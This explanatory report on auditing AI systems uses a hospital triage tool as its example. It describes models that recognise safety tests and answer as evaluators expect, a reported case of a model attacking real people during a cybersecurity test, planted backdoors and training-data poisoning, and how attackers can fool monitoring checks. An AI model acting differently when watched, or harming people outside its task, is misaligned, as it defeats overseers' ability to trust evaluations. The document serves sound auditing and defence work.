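Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, but a language model may behave differently in a test without anyone having programmed it to. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that its newer models can often detect tests. They may then give the answers that evaluators expect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns more generally that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

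A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret if the model can recognise tests. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognised the test.

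A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation weakens a bad result less than a good one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

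The effect on the hospital's checks could be large. The earlier test with ten planted records from the failing district had a power of 83%, but only if the tool handles planted records like any others and catches 40% of them. If the model behind the tool recognises half of the planted records and handles those as well as a sound tool would, the tool catches 60% overall and the power falls to 37%. If the model recognises all of them, the power is 3.3%, the same as the false alarm rate, so a pass gives no evidence that the tool is sound.

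### Comparing audited with live behaviour

Auditors can make a test harder to recognise by not announcing it and by using real cases. The test data also has to be consistent, because contradictions can reveal the test, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. For example, a hospital can run last month's real records through the tool under new patient numbers and dates, mixed in with that day's cases. Staff then remove the test results before they reach a ward.

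An auditor can rarely be sure that a test went unrecognised, so it helps to compare the answers given in the audit with those users received. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) suggests checking the data a platform supplies against data collected from volunteers or through simulated user accounts. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match what the public saw.

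That example comes from Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, who show how to do this when the two sources do not match perfectly even for an honest company. Suppose the auditor can match them correctly with probability a, so that a share 1 − a of comparisons disagree by mistake. If the company alters a share g of its answers, the share that disagree becomes

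g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a).

In an experiment on census records, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. Among 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches, and one that altered a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must measure the normal mismatch rate independently, because a company that supplies the figure can inflate it to hide its changes.

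The hospital has an easier task because it can log every flag itself. Over four days the faulty tool flags about 26 of 200 patients from the district. Suppose an auditor resubmits the same 200 records in an announced audit and the tool now flags 34, with eight patients gaining a flag and none losing one. The tool has then treated the same patients differently in the audit, and a sign test on the changes gives a p-value of 0.008.

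This could still have an innocent explanation, since the supplier may have updated the model after the audit or the auditor may have accessed it through a different interface. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' APIs and through their chat products. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs, and copying the products' instructions and settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chat product ran exactly the same version of each model, but an auditor who tests only the API cannot confirm this either.

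The hospital can separate these explanations by sending the 200 records twice on the same day and by the same route, once as a declared audit and once unannounced among ordinary patients. It should choose at random which version of each record goes first. If the declared versions still get more flags, an update or a different route is unlikely to be the cause, and the hospital has good reason to suspect that the tool or its supplier responds to the audit itself.

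## Whether the people who use a system notice its errors

An audit takes planning, but the people who use a system see its output every day, and many organisations count on them to catch bad advice. In hiring, for example, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. To test whether people do catch bad advice, researchers have knowingly given them wrong advice.

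### Clinicians and a biased model

In 2023 the medical journal JAMA published a large test of this kind by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

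Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions were systematically biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the patient's X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
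|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Showing clinicians explanations of an AI's biased predictions made no statistically significant difference to the harm from those predictions. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it communicates.

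Without explanations, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. If those effects held for any mix of patients, a model that was biased for more than about one patient in five would make clinicians less accurate than they would be without it.

### Training, experience and warnings

Doctors who have studied AI also follow its wrong advice. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

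Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. They also chose the right diagnosis less often (76.1% against 90.5%). These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The course did not prevent this harm, but because every doctor had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm.

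Experience seems to help people notice a system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group of the doctors also saw a warning, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw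 the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The experiment made it easier for the warning to work, because the researchers had planted the errors and the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to get a green light, since language models' errors are correlated.

Doctors may rely on AI less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. But the chatbot's advice contained no planted errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught them.

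### Biased recommendations in hiring

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the US to choose job candidates to interview. Each set of five contained two White candidates, two equally qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

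The AI recommendations were simulated, and the moderate level of bias was based on how real language models ranked such résumés. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
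| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. In some conditions, even those who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them. Taking a test of unconscious bias first made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

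Severe bias was visible on a single screen because the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Moderate bias, a 74% preference, becomes visible only over many sets of candidates, but each participant saw just one set with that bias.

### Why one clinician rarely sees the pattern

People can learn to distrust a system that is consistently wrong, but only if they find out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability alone, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly. The students' average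 confidence in those correct answers was 95%. The table shows how often the model changed their minds in the fifth discussion.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no statistically significant difference (second row). In the experiments, trust generally started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. A survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), fits this pattern. Students who had repeatedly come across citations invented by AI rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had.

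Clinicians who use the triage tool get little feedback about the patients it misses. When the tool wrongly flags a healthy patient, a doctor can often see the mistake within minutes, but a missed patient who comes back later may see a different doctor. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. The fault in the district causes the second type of error, where clinicians have no flag to question.

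It also seems plausible when the tool doesn't flag a patient. A care-home resident with a serious infection but no fever may look much like the many unflagged patients who are well, and telling them apart takes an examination or a blood test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Even a clinician who eventually learned of every miss would struggle to notice the change. Suppose 20 clinicians share the hospital's 1,000 daily patients equally. Without the fault, the tool misses 20 urgent patients a day, or one per clinician. The fault adds two a day, which raises each clinician's monthly total from about 30 to 33, while chance alone typically moves that total by five or six. A clinician who learned of only one miss in ten would know of about 3.3 a month instead of 3.

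### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

The hospital can make better use of its clinicians by asking them to record whether a patient needs urgent review before the software shows them the flag. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered medical questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers.

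Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers could count these changes only because they had the physicians' first answers.

In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's advice was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 and gave it up in 17. The first answers therefore contain 48 disagreements with the model's wrong advice, but a record of final decisions would contain only 31.

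In most of the cases where physicians gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, the wrong answer looked well supported. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source backed the model's answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did.

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice preserves an opinion that the advice could not have influenced, which the hospital can compare with the flags by district. It does not stop people from following bad advice, however. The physicians and the students in Jones and colleagues' study all recorded a judgement first, and many still changed their minds. To save time, the hospital could ask for first judgements on a random selection of patients. The software should hold back the flag only briefly, because some of those patients need urgent care.

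### Logging overrides

An override is a decision that goes against the advice, such as treating an unflagged patient as urgent. Overrides are easy to log if the software already stores the flag and the clinician's decision. But people also override good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than correct advice (39% against 28%), so a rise in overrides is weak evidence of a fault.

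A stronger objection to override logs is that the override rate also depends on habit and workload. In that experiment, presenting the advice differently changed how often people overrode it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant that was secretly set to be wrong about half the time. Under ordinary conditions, people who consulted the assistant rejected its wrong answers 20% of the time. When they received a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback, they rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, even though the advice was no worse.

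In another of their experiments, a 30-second limit raised the share of people who did not follow correct advice from 20% to 33%, although some may simply have run out of time. Heavy workload can also make people override a system less often. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip independent checks.

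The hospital can partly correct for this by comparing districts within the same month. Suppose clinicians normally upgrade 30% of the urgent patients the tool misses and 2% of the patients it correctly leaves unflagged, and that both rates fall by a third in a busy month.

| Month | Upgrades in the district | Upgrades elsewhere | District's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tool, normal workload | 33 | 633 | 5.0% |
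| Faulty tool, normal workload | 51 | 633 | 7.5% |
| Faulty tool, busy month | 34 | 422 | 7.5% |

In the busy month, the district's count is almost the same as when the tool was sound, but its share of all upgrades still shows the change. Comparing shares works only if the extra work affects every district equally. If one busy ward treats most of the district's patients, the hospital should compare how the same clinicians treat patients from different districts.

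After an alarm, doctors can review some of the upgraded patients to check whether they were urgent. A low override rate does not show that the tool is sound, because users may accept its errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Access to it also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

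### Pooling complaints

Complaints can reveal a pattern that no individual clinician can see, just as users' reports helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code. Each complaint needs to include details such as the patient's district, age and ward, which the software can add automatically.

Suppose clinicians learn of one in ten misses and report all of those. In a month, the hospital would receive about 60 complaints about a sound tool and 66 about the faulty one. An alarm set at 75 or more complaints would detect the fault in only about 15% of months, and it would go off in about 3% of months with a sound tool.

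Complaints about patients from the district would rise from 3 to 9 a month. An alarm set at 7 or more would detect the fault in 79% of months, again with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The hospital should also watch the district's share of all complaints, which would rise from 5% to 14%. A campaign encouraging staff to report more errors would raise complaints everywhere but should leave that share about the same.

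As with sampling by group, the categories have to match the patients the fault affects, so staff should also sort complaints by symptom and by whether the patient lives in a care home. They should raise the alarm thresholds to allow for the extra categories.

Users who notice that a system is wrong are still unlikely to know why. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who had received feedback on a consistently wrong assistant rated two possible explanations on a seven-point scale. Accidental errors averaged 5.7, and deliberate instructions to mislead them averaged 5.9. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answers.

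## Why deliberate corruption can pass these checks

An accidental fault takes no account of the hospital's checks, but an attacker can keep the damage where those checks are weakest.

The distortion can be small. The table shows how long the district's drift chart takes to detect shortfalls of different sizes, with the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% power as before. The calculation assumes that every suppressed flag belonged to an urgent patient.

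| Flags suppressed a day | Days to detect | Extra urgent patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 700 | 175 |

Halving the shortfall quadruples the time to detect it, so a smaller distortion does more total harm before anyone notices. The CUSUM chart doesn't solve this, because its allowance of one flag a day stops shortfalls smaller than that from adding up.

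The distortion can also affect very few people. If it affects one patient in 100,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including an affected patient. An attacker might want the tool to miss just one particular person. A sound tool already misses one urgent patient in five, so this miss would look like any other.

An attacker can design the distortion to pass the checks. If the hospital only counts flags, the attacker can add a flag on a healthy patient for each one removed, which keeps the total the same. If someone corrupts the tool before launch, the reference period contains the same fault, so a comparison with it shows no change.

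### Sensors that agree on a false reading

Engineers often check sensors against one another. The control centre of an electricity grid, for example, estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings, then checks how well the readings fit that estimate. Liu, Ning and Reiter show in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that coordinated false readings can pass this check.

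They model the readings as

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown quantities, H a matrix describing how each reading depends on those quantities, and e the measurement errors. The control centre calculates the best-fitting estimate, x̂, and the mismatch, z − Hx̂. It raises an alarm if the size of the mismatch (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of errors. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

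(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the mismatch has not changed at all.

As a simple example, three thermometers measure the temperature of a patient whose true temperature is 38.0 °C. Each reading should equal the temperature, so H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average. If each thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a threshold of about 0.24 gives a 5% false alarm rate.

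| False readings | Readings | Estimate | Size of mismatch | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1, 38.0, 37.9 | 38.0 | 0.14 | No |
| One, 2 degrees too low | 36.1, 38.0, 37.9 | 37.3 | 1.51 | Yes |
| Two, 2 degrees too low | 36.1, 36.0, 37.9 | 36.7 | 1.51 | Yes |
| All three, 2 degrees too low | 36.1, 36.0, 35.9 | 36.0 | 0.14 | No |

When two of the three readings are false, the alarm sounds, but the correct reading is the one furthest from the estimate, so staff who discarded the outlier would lose the only good reading. When all three are false, the estimate shows no fever and no alarm sounds. No calculation using only those three readings could detect this, because a patient at 36.0 °C could have produced the same numbers.

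With m readings and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n readings can always find false data of this kind. For the thermometers, that means controlling all three. In a large grid, a few meters may be enough, because each reading depends on only some of the quantities. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to change one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

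Real attacks would be harder. In the extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally known only to control centres. The attacker must also tamper with protected meters or their data, and experienced operators might still notice something odd. The proof uses a linear approximation of how power flows, so the effect on large grids may be limited.

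*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains just enough readings to determine all the unknown quantities.

This works because the false data must leave the secured readings unchanged. If H_s contains the rows of H for those readings, the attacker needs H_s c = 0. When the secured readings alone determine x, the only solution is c = 0, which means no error.

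Securing one of the patient's three thermometers is enough to prevent a large undetected error in the temperature estimate. Lowering the other two by 2 degrees would set off the alarm. Lowering them by 0.1 degrees usually would not, but it would change the estimate by only about 0.07 degrees.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inconsistent readings at least give a check something to find. A backdoor may produce no visible error until its trigger appears.

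Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The bank can easily test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might have built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, and it could sell this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, et al., 2022) proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect such a backdoor.

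The first concerns tests of outputs. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a malicious developer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To trigger the backdoor, an auditor would in effect have to forge a signature. Random samples, paired tests and searches for the worst-served group would all fail, however many cases the auditor tried. The theorem does not rule out finding the backdoor by examining the model's internals.

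The second theorem applies only to certain simple networks. It shows that no efficient procedure can distinguish a model with the backdoor from a clean one, even by inspecting all the weights and training data. This result assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

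The dishonest developer in this proof runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The bank could demand proof that the training ran as agreed and still receive a model with a backdoor, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output layer. Developers of large language models train all the layers, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The backdoor also has the weakness that anyone who sees an input before and after the developer adds the trigger can work out how to activate the backdoor on other inputs.

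If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. Many real backdoors are cruder, and tools that search for planted behaviour can find some of them.

Neither theorem shows that a fault like the one in the district could escape detection. An undetectable backdoor has to leave almost all ordinary answers unchanged, because otherwise an accuracy test would expose it. A tool that misses three of the district's five urgent patients every day will fail a hand-checked sample, whether the cause is an attacker or a faulty code list. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into patients' records to harm them through an undetectable backdoor.

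### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, and then the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is very likely to be 50. Even if someone has planted a wrong answer for 20 + 30, it does little harm because the program is rarely asked that exact question.

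Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for prediction models if the true outcomes nearly follow certain simple patterns, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a shallow decision tree. The methods need only the model's outputs and work regardless of how an attacker built the backdoor. But whether a patient needs urgent review probably doesn't follow such a simple pattern, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

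Another remedy discussed in the 2022 paper is for the bank to add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. This neutralises backdoors that depend on very small changes, but it fails if the trigger changes the application by more than the noise does. The paper also proves that a developer can rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged, so training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor.

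An attacker who can only plant training data has less power than one who builds the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn that rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with the model's weights and 1,000 such examples can learn it the same way. An attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models fit this result.

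To use the method, the hospital would need examples that contain the trigger, and it would probably have those only after an incident. It could then block similar inputs, but the result gives it no way to discover the backdoor beforehand.

### How much data an attacker has to poison

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of harmful documents needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger.

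About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were about the same length, a reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it.

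However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers normally give a model before release. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned only the first stage of training and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and it worked more often in larger models. On ordinary test requests, the poisoned models almost never showed the planted behaviour, and they were about as capable as clean models.

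This took much more poisoned text. The main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. With only 2,500 for one type of trigger, the share of test prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned agents to take a hidden harmful action when a trigger appeared. Across 161 training runs, no agent learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, and the agents' replies did not mention the harmful action. A separate monitor that checked each action before it ran caught every harmful action and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, *SilentCall* tested the monitor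 on only one type of harmful action.

The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour, and adding clean data gives little protection. All these experiments used hidden triggers, so they do not show how many altered patient records would make a triage tool miss ordinary patients from one district.

### Poisoning as a military weapon

Armed forces use AI systems to interpret surveillance data and identify targets, so their rivals have a reason to corrupt those systems. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI.

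Conti argues that poisoning data costs much less than finding and repairing the damage. Poisoning could also make commanders distrust a targeting system, and they may then hesitate or return to slower human judgment. But Conti acknowledges that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely, not certain. Adversaries can also screen their data, monitor their models and retaliate. US systems are exposed because they rely partly on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, the adversary could blame the United States.

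*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning a practical threat that could affect intelligence assessments and targeting. It warns that a planted behaviour could stay dormant until a crisis. A military system might then pass every check in peacetime, when there may be few true outcomes to test it against.

There is less evidence of actual use. Conti cites no case in which a state has poisoned another's military AI. None of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves a military system. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users quickly corrupted in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, two sources of training data; the Russian-linked Pravda network, which places content where AI models may pick it up; and a study of poisoned data for dosing the drug warfarin.

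These cases and the laboratory experiments show that poisoning is feasible, but reaching a military's private training data is much harder than feeding false content to a public chatbot. An attacker would also struggle to find out whether the poisoning had worked. Neither of these two works gives a military example, but this is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, since the attacker would want to keep it secret and the victim might not notice or admit it.

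### Which checks still work against an attacker

Each of the earlier checks can fail against an attacker, but some are much harder to defeat than others.

| Check | How an attacker could defeat it | When it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample checked by hand | Alter the records that reviewers read, or affect very few patients | The fault affects enough ordinary patients, and nobody can predict the sample |
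| Planted cases | Make the tool treat them differently | They resemble real patients and change often |
| Independent data | Falsify both sources | At least one source is out of reach |
| Second model | Poison data that both models learned from | The models have different developers and training data |
| Drift charts | Keep the totals normal, or corrupt the tool before the reference period | The tampering is large or sudden |
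| Accuracy estimates without true outcomes | Corrupt the scores that the estimates use | The attacker cannot influence those scores, and the method's assumption holds |
| Tests for unannounced changes | Corrupt the model before the first test | The tampering comes later and affects the tested answers |
| Audit | Prepare for it, as Volkswagen did | It is unannounced, and auditors compare the results with live behaviour |
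| Users' judgments and complaints | Keep the errors plausible and scattered | Users can examine the patient themselves |

A random sample is one of the strongest checks because its chance of detecting a fault depends on how often the tool is wrong, regardless of why. The review of ten urgent patients would detect the fault in the district just as reliably if an attacker had caused it. The hospital should draw the sample only after the tool has produced its flags, and store those flags where the attacker cannot edit them.

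Suppose the hospital reviews a tenth of the district's unflagged patients. If it always does so on Mondays, an attacker can suppress flags on other days without being caught by the review. If it chooses patients at random, an attacker who suppresses 22 flags has a 90% chance that reviewers will see at least one of those patients. This works even if the attacker knows the procedure, as long as they can't predict which patients will be chosen. *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita, 2022) similarly proposes choosing at random which sensors a power grid uses for its estimate. Random choice would not help with the three thermometers if all of them were false, because any selection would agree.

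Reviewers also need information that the attacker could not change. If someone deletes a fever from a patient's record before the tool reads it, the tool may correctly judge the altered record as not urgent. A doctor who reviews the same record will probably agree. Reviewers could catch the change by comparing the record with the ambulance crew's own copy of the temperature, a reading from a secured thermometer, or a judgment that a nurse recorded after examining the patient and before seeing the tool's flag.

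The accuracy estimates are among the weakest checks because many of them use the tool's own scores. Even without an attacker, these estimates made the failing district look nearly normal. Someone who controls the model could make the scores even more reassuring.

If an attacker targets a single patient, even a perfect measurement of the error rate will not reveal the attack. Staff would have to compare the record the tool received with that patient's original measurements, and run the record again on a copy of the tool that they trust.

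## Inspecting a model and its training data for planted behaviour

If the hospital suspects that someone corrupted its triage tool on purpose, testing more outputs may not show whether this happened, since an attacker can leave almost all of them unchanged. An investigator who can also see the training data, the change records or the model itself can look for the tampering directly.

### What records can prove

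Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that load and run the model, and ordinary malware scanners are designed to find such code. An attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the model's weights, where it is part of a very large table of numbers. Good records can help show where either kind of tampering happened.

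| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sources and dates | Which training cases came from a suspect source | Whether anyone altered them |
| Originals kept by the source | That the training copy differs from the original | Whether the original was correct |
| Signed copy of the model | That the hospital runs the file the supplier signed | Whether that file was clean |
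| Log of changes | Which account changed what, and when | Who was using the account, and why |

A signed copy relies on a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and the hospital calculates the hash of its own file and compares the two. If someone corrupted the training data before the supplier signed the model, the hashes will still match.

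Comparing the training data with the originals can prove that it was changed. Suppose a clinic supplied past cases, and an attacker changed 2% of them from "urgent" to "not urgent" on their way to the developers. An investigator who compares 149 randomly chosen cases with the clinic's own files has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered case. The comparison fails if the attacker changed the clinic's files too. A log of changes can also be altered, so the hospital should store it where the people whose changes it records cannot edit it.

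### Retraining without a suspect source

An altered record may have had no effect on the model. The developers can test whether the clinic's cases caused the fault by retraining the model without them. Two training runs rarely give identical models, so they need several runs. Removing any data can also change the result, so for comparison they also need to retrain the model without an equally large random batch of the district's other cases. They then run each model on the same 200 patients from the district. A sound tool flags about 34 of these patients, and the faulty one flags about 26.

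| Training data | Flags in five runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 25, 26, 26, 27, 28 |
| Without a random batch | 25, 26, 27, 27, 28 |
| Without the clinic's cases | 33, 34, 34, 35, 36 |

In these invented results, every model trained without the clinic's cases raises more flags than every model trained without the random batch. If it made no difference which batch the developers removed, the chance of this would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. The clinic's cases therefore very probably caused the fault. The result doesn't show that anyone altered them deliberately, since a clerk using the wrong code could have had the same effect.

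If retraining on all the data (the first row) had given about 34 flags, the investigator would suspect that someone had changed the model after training or tampered with the original training run.

If the developers don't suspect a particular source, they can retrain the model with half the sources left out at a time. If one of 16 sources is responsible, four rounds are enough to identify it. Retraining is affordable for a small triage model but very expensive for a large language model, and only the supplier can do it. Retraining reveals a backdoor only if the test patients' records contain the trigger.

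### A blind audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a goal planted in a language model. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams examined the model without knowing what its makers had done to it, and three found the goal.

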